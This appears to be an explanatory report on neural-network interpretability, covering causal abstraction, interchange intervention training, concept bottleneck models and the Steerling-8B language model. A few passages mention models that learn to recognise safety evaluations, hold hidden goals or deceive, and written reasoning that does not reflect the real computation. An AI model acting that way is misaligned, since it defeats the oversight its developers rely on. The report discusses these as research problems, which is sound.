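# Imposing algorithms on neural networks versus discovering the ones they learn

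## What it means to say that a network runs an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program that people train instead of writing. Its developers choose the layout, the data and the training procedure, and a computer then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network gives good answers. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows to label a photograph or continue a sentence, and in almost all cases nobody knows them. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people decide how such a model learns but not what it learns.

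There are two broad ways to know which steps a network carries out. Researchers can choose all or part of an algorithm beforehand and train the network to carry it out, which gives an imposed algorithm. Or they can train the network freely and then study it until they can describe the computation that training produced. That description is a discovered algorithm. A middle course is to train for structure that people can read more easily, without choosing what the network should compute. All of these approaches assume that a large amount of arithmetic can run an algorithm in some definite sense, so we need to define that sense first.

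### Weights, activations and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its first layer turns that list into a new one. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, usually followed by a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, and the last layer's numbers represent the answer, such as one score for each possible digit. The multipliers in these sums, called weights, are the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input.

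Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. This distance is called the loss. The program then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this a very large number of times.

Anyone who has a network's weights can follow every multiplication, and in that sense its behaviour is easy to explain, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. But no one can judge from a record of a billion multiplications whether the network is safe to deploy. People want a description that is less detailed than the arithmetic but more detailed than a table of inputs and outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) identifies this with what David Marr, writing about human vision and the brain,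 called the algorithmic level.

A table of a network's inputs and outputs does not show which algorithm the network runs, because different algorithms can produce the same table. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites image classifiers that learned to recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test set full of anglers holding fish, such a classifier could match one that looks at fins, but a photograph of a fish in water would tell the two apart. Sometimes no input would distinguish two networks. One might add three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third, and another by starting with the last two, and their outputs would always agree. Networks also sometimes use methods that a person would not think of. The same paper mentions a small network that learned modular addition (addition as on a clock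 face) using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

Researchers state a claim about the method exactly by writing the supposed algorithm as a causal model, a small program of named variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. Anyone can overwrite a variable's value and see how that changes the result. In Stanford AI Lab's walkthrough, which uses the three-number adder, the causal model takes inputs x, y and z, computes S = x + y, keeps z in a separate variable, and adds that variable to S.

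A hypothesis about a network also needs a mapping, which states which part of the network stands for which variable. (The papers call this an "alignment", which elsewhere in AI means giving a system the right goals.) Suppose the mapping assigns S to one particular hidden unit. The test, called an interchange intervention, runs the network on a base input but replaces that unit's activation with the one it had on a source input. With [1, 3, 5] as base and [4, 5, 6] as source, S in the causal model changes from 4 to 9, and the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also gives 14 after the swap, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. If the unit held y + z instead, the network would give 1 + 11 = 12, and the hypothesis would fail even though the network adds perfectly.

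When the two agree for every base and every source, and for every variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Partial success is far more common, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define a score for it, the interchange intervention accuracy. For a single variable V it is

$$\frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,s\in I}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{Int}(C,b,s,V)=\kappa\big(\mathrm{Int}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

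where I is the set of inputs, C the causal model, N the network, and Π(V) the part of the network that the mapping assigns to V. Int(C, b, s, V) is the output of C on base b when V has the value it takes on source s, and likewise for the network. The function κ translates the network's raw output into the causal model's terms, for instance by picking the class with the highest score. The bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they do not, so the whole expression is the share of swaps on which they agree. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and what remains is ordinary agreement of outputs. Behavioural testing therefore covers only |I| of the |I|² cases.

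Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes logical "and" on two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden unit is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. Its second hidden unit is 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" when the two units sum to more than 1, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The causal model has one variable for each input and a rule that joins them by "and", and the mapping pairs each variable with a hidden unit. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 0) as source, swapping the first variable in the causal model makes both variables true, so the output is true. Swapping the first hidden unit in the network gives values of 0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the output is false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%. They fail because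 each unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum passes 1 only when both of these small contributions are present. A single update of the weights, aimed at one such failure, raises the accuracy to 100%. The updated network gives the same answers as the original on ordinary inputs, but only the updated one computes them in the way the causal model describes.

The intervention forces the network into a state it would never reach by itself, since no input puts 0.45 and 0.5 into the two units together. The low score therefore does not predict an error on any of the four inputs. But the failure does refute the claim under test, which was about how the network gets its answers and so covers what would happen if the parts had other values. In larger networks, such a failure also matters in practice, because nobody can test every input they will receive, and Stanford AI Lab argues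 that a network that performs well without following the intended structure may behave unsystematically in unfamiliar settings.

In realistic networks the score is nearly always below 100%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats perfect abstraction as unlikely for any network trained on a complex real-world task, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes the computation that produces the output. Researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of pairs, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Even a toy task with 81 inputs has 6,561 pairs for each variable. The score also depends on both the causal model and the mapping, so a low score may only mean that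 the researchers mapped the model's variables to the wrong parts of the network.

A variable in the algorithm may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a unit or group of units. In a worked example in *Causal Abstraction*, two hidden units encode two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so neither unit equals either input, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both exactly. In such cases, researchers rotate the activations, make the swap, and rotate back. This makes the test much more flexible, but it also enlarges the set of mappings someone might try, which affects whether a good score identifies a single algorithm.

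### Information present and information used

An older tool that takes less work is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, an adder could have a spare hidden unit that holds x + y exactly but whose outgoing connection has a weight of zero. A probe on that unit would score perfectly, though the unit contributes nothing to the output. An interchange intervention would reveal this. Replacing 4 with 9 in the spare unit leaves the output at 9, whereas the causal model adds 5 to the new value and gives 14.

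Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. Stanford AI Lab describes its own practice in roughly the same way. The number of possible mappings is astronomically large, and probes help narrow it to a few worth testing. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a monitor triggered by signs of deception in a network's activations could be valuable, even if it cannot tell a network that is deceiving from one that is reading about deception. But a correlation of this kind would not support the claim that the network runs a particular algorithm.

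### Engineering and reverse engineering

People can either specify in advance the algorithm a network will run or look for it afterwards. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, compared this choice to the one between engineering and reverse engineering in a short post of November 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*. In what he calls a gross simplification, deep learning produces advanced systems that people do not understand well, and better reverse engineering would help people understand them. "Well-founded AI", a term he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, produces systems that people understand but that are less advanced, and better engineering would make them more capable. He sees competitiveness as a reason to start with deep learning and safety as a reason to start with well-founded AI, but adds that researchers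 can pursue both approaches.

He is unsure whether it is easier to design an understandable network or to reverse-engineer a finished one, and he suspects that both involve the same underlying difficulty. He considers one argument for reverse engineering, which is that some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, so people might recognise a good explanation of a finished network more easily than they could design an understandable one. This assumes that people can reliably tell good explanations from bad, which he thinks cannot be verified. A commenter replied that engineering does not remove the need for reverse engineering, because even a large, properly documented codebase contains bugs and interactions that its programmers never intended. The response in the thread was that the main obstacle is people's limited ability to understand an explanation of anything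 so complex, and that reverse engineering does not remove this obstacle either. Both remarks seem right, and together they are a reason not to treat either route as the safe default.

An imposed algorithm is not quite engineering in Krueger's sense. People specify the computation, but training still sets the weights, and the network may meet the specification while doing other things besides. Sharkey and colleagues, in their review of January 2025, draw a related line within interpretability research. One line of work builds systems that are interpretable by design, from decision trees to networks that must pass their predictions through human concepts. Mechanistic interpretability instead takes networks that have learned to generalise and investigates the mechanisms behind it. (Between the two in time came methods for explaining single decisions, which matter less here.)

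### How much people can impose

People can impose an algorithm on a network to different degrees. At the strong end, they specify a whole program, with its variables and the rules that connect them, and train the network until interchange interventions on it give the program's answers. The training loss is a version of the accuracy test above that training can optimise. Even such a program can leave part of the task unspecified. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which one handwritten digit points to another, and their causal model specifies the pointing but leaves digit recognition to the network. People can go further and set the weights by hand, without training, as *Causal Abstraction* does for a small demonstration network. That removes any doubt about the algorithm but is not a practical way to build a capable system.

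A weaker demand fixes only the concepts. In a concept bottleneck, the network must first predict a set of human-named properties and then make its final prediction from those. People choose the properties, and the network learns how to compute and use them. A still weaker demand applies only to the visible steps. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and its trainers can reward each written step. This is called process supervision, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Process supervision constrains the text, but the activations that produce the text may not follow the same steps. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning was not entirely faithful to the process behind the answer.

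Some work falls between imposition and discovery: researchers write down an algorithm, then test whether it describes a network trained without regard to it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) set out this procedure, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a finished language model. Consider the task of deciding, for two pairs of shapes, whether both pairs match or neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and compares the results. This program isn't visible in the weights of a network trained on the task, but *Causal Abstraction* reports that researchers could find a rotation of the network's activations under which the program is a causal abstraction of the network. People supplied the algorithm, as with imposition, but the result counts as discovery because training never pushed the network towards that algorithm, so the test could have failed.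 The discovery is limited, since such a test can only confirm or reject algorithms the researchers thought of and will not turn up an unexpected Fourier transform.

### Three grounds of comparison

A network that has to follow a human algorithm may miss a better method it would have learned on its own. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train directly for interpretable activations have not performed competitively. Discovery leaves the network unchanged, but researchers then have to work out what algorithm it learned.

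Both imposed and discovered algorithms can fail to describe faithfully what a network computes. A network with an imposed algorithm may also have a residual channel, which is any path from input to output that the algorithm does not describe. A discovered algorithm may be a plausible explanation that fits the tests researchers ran but not the network's computation.

The last ground is evidence about misaligned cognition, meaning internal computation with aims or methods that the developers did not intend, such as hidden goals or deception. Behavioural tests are weakest here, because a model that passes a safety evaluation may only have learned to recognise evaluations, as Barez and colleagues point out. Nobody would write a hidden goal into an algorithm they meant to impose, so any hidden goal in a network with an imposed algorithm lies in the computation that the algorithm leaves out. A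 discovered algorithm could include the goal if the discovery methods can detect it.

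## Training a network to run a given program

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely a trained network follows a causal model. Geiger and colleagues turned this measure into a training objective and called the method interchange intervention training (IIT). They argue that for many tasks, someone can write down at least part of the right causal structure, from common sense or advanced science. Ordinary training uses only inputs and correct outputs, so where the examples have gaps, the network may learn a method that works only on inputs like those examples. A program written by someone who understands the task also covers the gaps. A network with the program's structure should therefore handle unfamiliar combinations correctly, and people could reason about the network by reading the program. The network would still learn from data whatever the program leaves out.

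Geiger and colleagues compare IIT with two simpler methods that also use such a program. In multi-task training, researchers attach small classifiers to the network and train everything together, so that the classifiers can predict the program's intermediate values from chosen activations. This puts the information into the activations but, as with a probe, doesn't show whether the network uses it. In data augmentation, researchers combine parts of existing inputs into new ones and use the program to label them. This constrains the network's answers but not how it computes them.

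### The training step

Researchers first write the causal model and choose the mapping from its variables to parts of the network. For a variable V, training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two training inputs, a base and a source.
2. Perform the interchange intervention on V in the program, and keep the output as the target.
3. Perform the matching intervention on the network, overwriting the activations that the mapping assigns to V in the base run with those from the source run.
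4. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust the weights to bring it closer.

The target often matches neither input's correct answer. In the earlier swap on the three-number adder, the correct sums were 9 and 15, but the target would be 14. The program computes the target, so nobody has to label such cases by hand.

Added up over all pairs of inputs, the quantity to reduce is

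$$\sum_{b,s\in I}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{Int}(C,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{Int}(N^{\theta},b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

where N^θ is the network with weights θ and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for interchange intervention accuracy. That formula counts exact agreements, and a small change to a weight usually leaves such a count as it was, so it gives training no direction to move in. The loss replaces the count with a distance that changes smoothly. It also works on the network's raw scores, which is why the translation κ has dropped out.

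The training program traces the error backwards from the output to find how each weight contributed to it. It follows the overwritten activations back through the source run and the remaining activations back through the base run, so weights between the input and the swap receive two corrections from one step. The correction through the source run trains the mapped activations to carry V in a form that the rest of the network can use with any base input. If those activations also carried information about another variable that affects the answer, the swap would copy that information too and corrupt the output, so training discourages this.

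The method requires overwriting activations at will, which is unusually easy in neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure and set the small-scale variables with perfect precision.

### The guarantee at zero loss

If the loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This holds provided that Loss is never negative and is zero only when the network's output, translated by κ, equals the program's output. A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero, so the network and the program agree for every base and every source, as causal abstraction requires for V. They therefore also agree on every ordinary input.

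Real training runs do not meet these conditions. The sum covers all pairs of inputs, but training can use only pairs from its data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also cannot reach zero, because a network with finite scores never gives any class a probability of exactly 1. Geiger and colleagues do not expect a loss of zero in general, and report the measured accuracy instead. Each term also swaps only one variable, so the loss does not test what happens when two variables take their values from different sources. Nor does it constrain parts of the network outside the mapping, a gap that *InterpBench* (2024) addresses with a stricter version of the method.

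A causal model can be an abstraction of a network even when the network's loss is well above zero, as with the small network for logical "and".

### One update worked by hand

That network's hidden units have weights [0.45, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.5]. With its threshold written as a bias of −1, a positive output means "true". The network outputs −1 for (0, 0), −0.45 for (0, 1), −0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.05 for (1, 1).

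The six failures all occur on swaps for which the program gives "true". Taking the first unit from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05. Taking the first from (1, 0) and the second from (1, 1), or the first from (1, 1) and the second from (0, 1), gives exactly 0, which is not positive. Swapping either variable can produce each of these three combinations, which makes six failures.

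The update uses the first of these combinations, with (0, 1) as base and (1, 0) as source. An output of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.4875 for "true". The target is 1, so the error is 0.5125. With a step size of 0.1, which reproduces the published weights, each weight rises by 0.05125 times the rate at which the output depends on it:

- The bias goes from −1 to −0.9488.
- The output weights, both 1 at first, rise in proportion to the units' values of 0.45 and 0.5, to 1.0231 and 1.0256.
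- The first unit's value came from the source run, where the first input was 1, so its weight on that input goes from 0.45 to 0.5012.
- The second unit's value came from the base run, where the second input was 1, so its weight on that input goes from 0.5 to 0.5512.
- The two weights of 0.05 stay where they are, because the inputs they multiply were 0.

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13, which means "true". The two combinations that gave exactly 0 now give about 0.18, and all 32 swaps come out right. But the loss on the repaired swap has fallen only from about 0.72 to 0.63, and each unit still depends slightly on the other input. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, so it can be perfect even when the network has not separated the two variables cleanly.

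### Digits that point to other digits

The first of three experiments with larger networks uses images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the correct answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions. For example, none has a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. The experiment tests whether the network has learned a general rule that also covers these missing cases.

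The causal model looks up the label of each digit and then applies the pointer rule. Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and mapped the four digit variables to the four quarters of an early layer. They also swapped activations between positions, for instance by moving the activations for the bottom-left digit of one image into the top-right place of another. This is legitimate if the four variables have the same type, as when a programmer declares four variables to be integers.

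| Training method | Correct answers, test (%) | Interchange accuracy, training (%) | Interchange accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT with multi-task | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT without typed variables | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

All six networks answered more than 99% of the training images correctly, so training accuracy could not distinguish them. The standard network scored zero on the test, worse than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Presumably it had learned that certain digits are never the answer when they appear in certain positions.

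The network trained without typed variables had the highest interchange accuracy on training images but failed the test almost completely. If swaps only move a top-right digit to the top-right position of another image, they can never put a 1 there, because no training image has a 1 in that position. Swaps between positions can. Much of the success therefore came from the added human knowledge that a digit means the same thing in any position, and the program's structure was not enough without it. The result also shows that a network can reach a low training loss and still fail on inputs outside the training data.

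Data augmentation, which here means swapping quarters of the images themselves, uses the same knowledge as IIT and comes within about three points of it. That is less surprising given that IIT's mapping is to quarters of an early layer. Geiger and colleagues attribute the standard network's 88.80% to the way this kind of network keeps information in place from layer to layer. A quarter of an early layer mostly reflects the same quarter of the image, so overwriting it is close to replacing that part of the picture. Swapping activations also cannot show whether they hold a digit's label or something closer to its image, since either would lead to the same answer. The digit task is good evidence that IIT helps a network generalise, but rather weak evidence that it gives the network new internal structure.

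### Following commands and comparing sentences

The second experiment, a navigation task, required a more complex mapping. The network receives a small grid world and a written command to go to an object, and must produce the sequence of moves. The causal model reads the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, works out the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and outputs the moves. Geiger and colleagues took the 75 numbers that represent the command's noun in the network and assigned 25 each to size, colour and shape. They divided another 100 numbers between the two distances. They did not base this division on anything in the network, so training had to create it.

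IIT helped, but unevenly. When the command asked for a small cylinder, a combination absent from training, networks produced the exact sequence of moves in 41.67% of cases with standard training, 65.65% with IIT, and 74.84% with IIT and multi-task training. For an unfamiliar pairing of colour and shape, multi-task training alone did slightly better than IIT alone. For targets to the south-west, a direction left out of training, the corresponding scores for the first three methods were 0%, 0.26% and 14.72%. The causal model solves all of these cases, so most of the networks were still far from running it.

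The third experiment trained BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text, to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. After ordinary training on this task, BERT had reached about 90% accuracy, and an earlier interchange analysis had found that it partly represented how matching phrases in the two sentences relate. Geiger and colleagues reasoned that teaching it to represent this relation fully would solve the task. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For instance, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The program combines this relation with the rest of both sentences to get the final label. They mapped the variable to the activations above the verb of the first sentence and tried six layers.

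From layer 6 onwards, IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. It did worse in the first few layers, perhaps because the network had not yet combined enough of the words for the relation to be available. Data augmentation also gave perfect answers, but with very low interchange accuracy. The two methods therefore differed clearly, as they had not with the digits, because only the IIT network had the intended structure at the intended place. The network trained with data augmentation may still have computed the relation somewhere the mapping did not cover. But without some search for it, a developer would have learned nothing from the network's perfect accuracy about how it reached its answers.

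### What people have to supply

In IIT, the researcher provides the causal model or the mapping, and training imposes it on the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this with the method it proposes, in which the network has to infer its own functional organisation.

People must be able to run the program, because it produces the targets. It may leave part of the work to the network, but training still needs the value of every mapped variable for every input. In the digit task, the program cannot read handwriting, so it takes the four digits from existing labels. If people know the steps of a task but have no record of the intermediate values, someone would first have to produce those values.

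Finding a workable mapping takes some trial and error. In the digit task, layers closer to the output were ineffective, and each quarter had to lie directly above the digit it stood for. In the navigation task, Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of mapping substantially affected performance and generalisation. They also found that the way they paired bases with sources mattered, but left this effect for later research. A failed run is therefore hard to interpret, since the program may be wrong for the task or the researchers may have put its variables in the wrong place.

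Anyone with a complete and accurate program could simply run it, so IIT makes most sense when the program is partial or impractical to run. A study of blood glucose was an attempt to use IIT on a program that was impractical to run.

### A simulator as the program

A forecast of blood glucose helps people with type 1 diabetes choose how much insulin to inject. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used a simulator of glucose and insulin in the body as the causal model. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments. But such simulators may need too much computation for a wearable insulin pump, and this one uses 51 constants for each patient that are expensive to measure. The network used only 20 inputs, including recent glucose readings,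 the meal's carbohydrates and the insulin dose.

The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. Esponera and Cinà built a network of 13 small modules, one for each quantity, and connected them in the same pattern as the simulator's equations. They generated 200 virtual patients for training and validation, and tested the network on the simulator's original 30. The network predicted glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast.

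The researchers had to change the simulator to fit the network, so the network learned a modified version of it. The network computes its forecast in one pass, so they compressed the simulator's many time steps into one. This created two loops, in each of which two quantities depended on each other, and the researchers removed terms from the equations to break them. Those loops carry some of the feedback between glucose and insulin, and removing them noticeably changed the simulator's output, although the differences stayed within a range that doctors consider safe.

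With the amended simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times. Its mean squared error was about 96 (mg/dL)² lower at 60 minutes and 128 lower at 120 minutes, and its results varied less between training runs. But the ranges for the two methods overlapped, and Esponera and Cinà had too few results to test whether the difference was significant. With the original simulator, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every error measure at every time. The best of them had a mean squared error of about 1,340 at 60 minutes, against roughly 500 for two published models that also use expert knowledge, though those models were tested on fewer patients. All of the test patients were simulated, so the study provides little evidence yet about real ones.

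The IIT loss fell during training but never reached zero. Because each of its terms concerns one variable, Esponera and Cinà could see which parts of the simulator the network had failed to learn, which a single accuracy figure for the whole network would not have shown. The worst were the modules for glucose in the blood plasma, in the body's tissues and under the skin. The first two have some of the most complex equations, and the third takes its input from the first.

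They also warn that IIT does not correct a wrong causal model. If the simulator misdescribes the body, training pushes the network towards the same mistake. They propose a future experiment that would deliberately impose false knowledge and test how well the network performs despite it.

### Large language models

BERT is tiny by the standards of current language models. Esponera and Cinà list two other early uses of IIT, also on language models of that generation. Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to help a smaller model imitate BERT, and Huang and colleagues (2023) used a typed version to train models that process text in word fragments to represent individual characters. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used IIT to make a large language model run a program that people wrote. The main obstacle is probably that IIT requires a program, and nobody can write down an algorithm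 for answering arbitrary questions.

Two recent studies come close to this. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a system to explain in words a classifier's decisions, such as labelling a meme offensive. The system contains GPT-2 small, an early language model, and its training includes an IIT loss. But it has to match the structure of the classifier, which is another neural network, and the swaps take place in a copy of the classifier's final layers, outside the language model.

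The other study is more closely related and used newer models. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal values, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. Most of the main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports on new text were accurate. Then the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation and asked again. For neurons in late layers, and for words further from the question, the reports were no better than chance at tracking the new value. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Data augmentation had likewise led BERT to give right answers that did not come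 from the intended place.

To fix this, they also overwrote the activation with a random value during training and trained the model to report that value. They combined this with the ordinary objective and a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions. The reports then matched overwritten values much better, especially in the middle layers, and stayed as accurate as before on natural ones. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

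This differs from IIT proper because the inserted values are random instead of coming from a source input. The only structure imposed is that the report should depend on the activation, which is much less than a program with several steps. Even this was hard to extend. A model trained to report on some neurons or layers could not report on others, and with a fixed amount of training data the method worked for at most two layers or ten neurons at once.

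## Fixing the concepts a network must use

People can often list what a good answer depends on even when nobody can write the program that IIT needs. A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones, but probably could not write rules for recognising a bone spur from pixels. Some researchers therefore fix only the concepts the network has to use and leave the rest to training.

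### Concept bottleneck models

The usual starting point is *Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea that had fallen behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. They split a network into two functions. The first, g, maps the input x to k numbers, one for each concept. The second, f, computes the answer from those numbers alone. To convert an existing design, they resize one layer to k units and add a loss that pulls each unit towards the label for its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer, but at test time the network predicts the concepts itself.

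With both losses together, training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

where L_Y measures the error in the answer y, L_C the error in each concept c, and λ how much the concepts count. This is joint training, and it lets the network bend the concepts a little if that improves the answer. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes but cannot change the concepts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and meets g's mistakes only at test time.

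A bottleneck is stricter than multi-task training because the network must compute its answer from the concepts alone. It also assigns each concept its own unit in advance.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

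| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But this was a favourable case, because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, joint training was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, and the two stricter schemes were more than six points less accurate. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the clinical concepts in the ordinary knee network, and the probes' average error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. An ordinary network may not represent the concepts people would look for, at least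 not in a form that a linear probe can read.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct a concept at test time. If the network reports a bone spur where the radiologist sees a flaw in the image, the radiologist can overwrite that number and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent version did best because its f had learned from true values. In a joint version with a very small λ, corrections made the grades slightly worse because the units had drifted from the concepts they were supposed to represent. The bird results are optimistic, since the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes and assumed that the person correcting them made no mistakes.

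Such a correction changes the network's estimate of a concept, but it does not show what would happen if the knee itself changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling could then improve the prediction, although reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

As with the digit task, human knowledge can help a network generalise. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck versions misidentified between 48% and 50%. A concept such as black wings applies to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and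 colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help in this way.

### From X-rays to language

Ten concepts nearly determine a knee grade, but no short list covers everything that affects the next word of a text, and a strict bottleneck discards whatever the list leaves out. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers responded with hybrid bottlenecks, which add a second path for the missing information, which this report calls a residual channel. Koh and colleagues had already considered such a path and noted that it may also carry information about the listed concepts, so that correcting a concept's unit no longer corrects everything that depends on the concept.

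CB-LLM, a hybrid bottleneck for language models from 2025, tries to prevent this with adversarial training, which penalises the second path for containing any information that would reveal the concepts. Other designs represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, to capture finer differences in meaning. Some drop human concepts altogether and learn the bottleneck's features from data. The concept lists stayed small. For sorting news articles, CB-LLM used categories such as sport and business, which would be of little use to a model that also has to write code.

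### A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs applied the idea to a general language model, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about eight billion weights and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a diffusion language model, so it learned by filling in hidden tokens in a text. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token after another.

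People could not label that much text by hand, so the team built an annotation pipeline called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model attach free-form tags to each, covering topic, tone and purpose. This produced 14 million different tags, which a clustering program sorted into 80,000 groups. The team threw out about 17,000 groups that the language model rated as incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained. They then trained a smaller network to assign these concepts and used it to label all 11 billion passages of the training text.

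People chose the procedure but not the concepts themselves. The vocabulary still counts as imposed because it existed before Steerling-8B and training pushed the model to use it. But a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues used human raters to check for this. Nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Raters then scored possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

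The names therefore seem good, though this second stage covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. The labels on individual passages are noisier. A language model rated the relevance of the labelling network's labels on passages that network had not seen. The average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Neither check involved Steerling-8B, so neither can show what its internal variables came to represent.

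### The concept module

Steerling-8B's bottleneck sits near the very end of the network. The earlier layers produce a list of numbers h at each position in the text, and in most language models the final step would turn h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum:

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each named concept i has a learned vector K_i and an activation k_i, between 0 and 1, which is the strength with which the concept is present. The second sum works the same way for about 100,000 further concepts without labels or names, which Madsen and colleagues call unknown concepts. Training can use these to represent whatever the named concepts miss. The remainder ε is h minus both sums. At each position, the finished model includes only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones in the sums.

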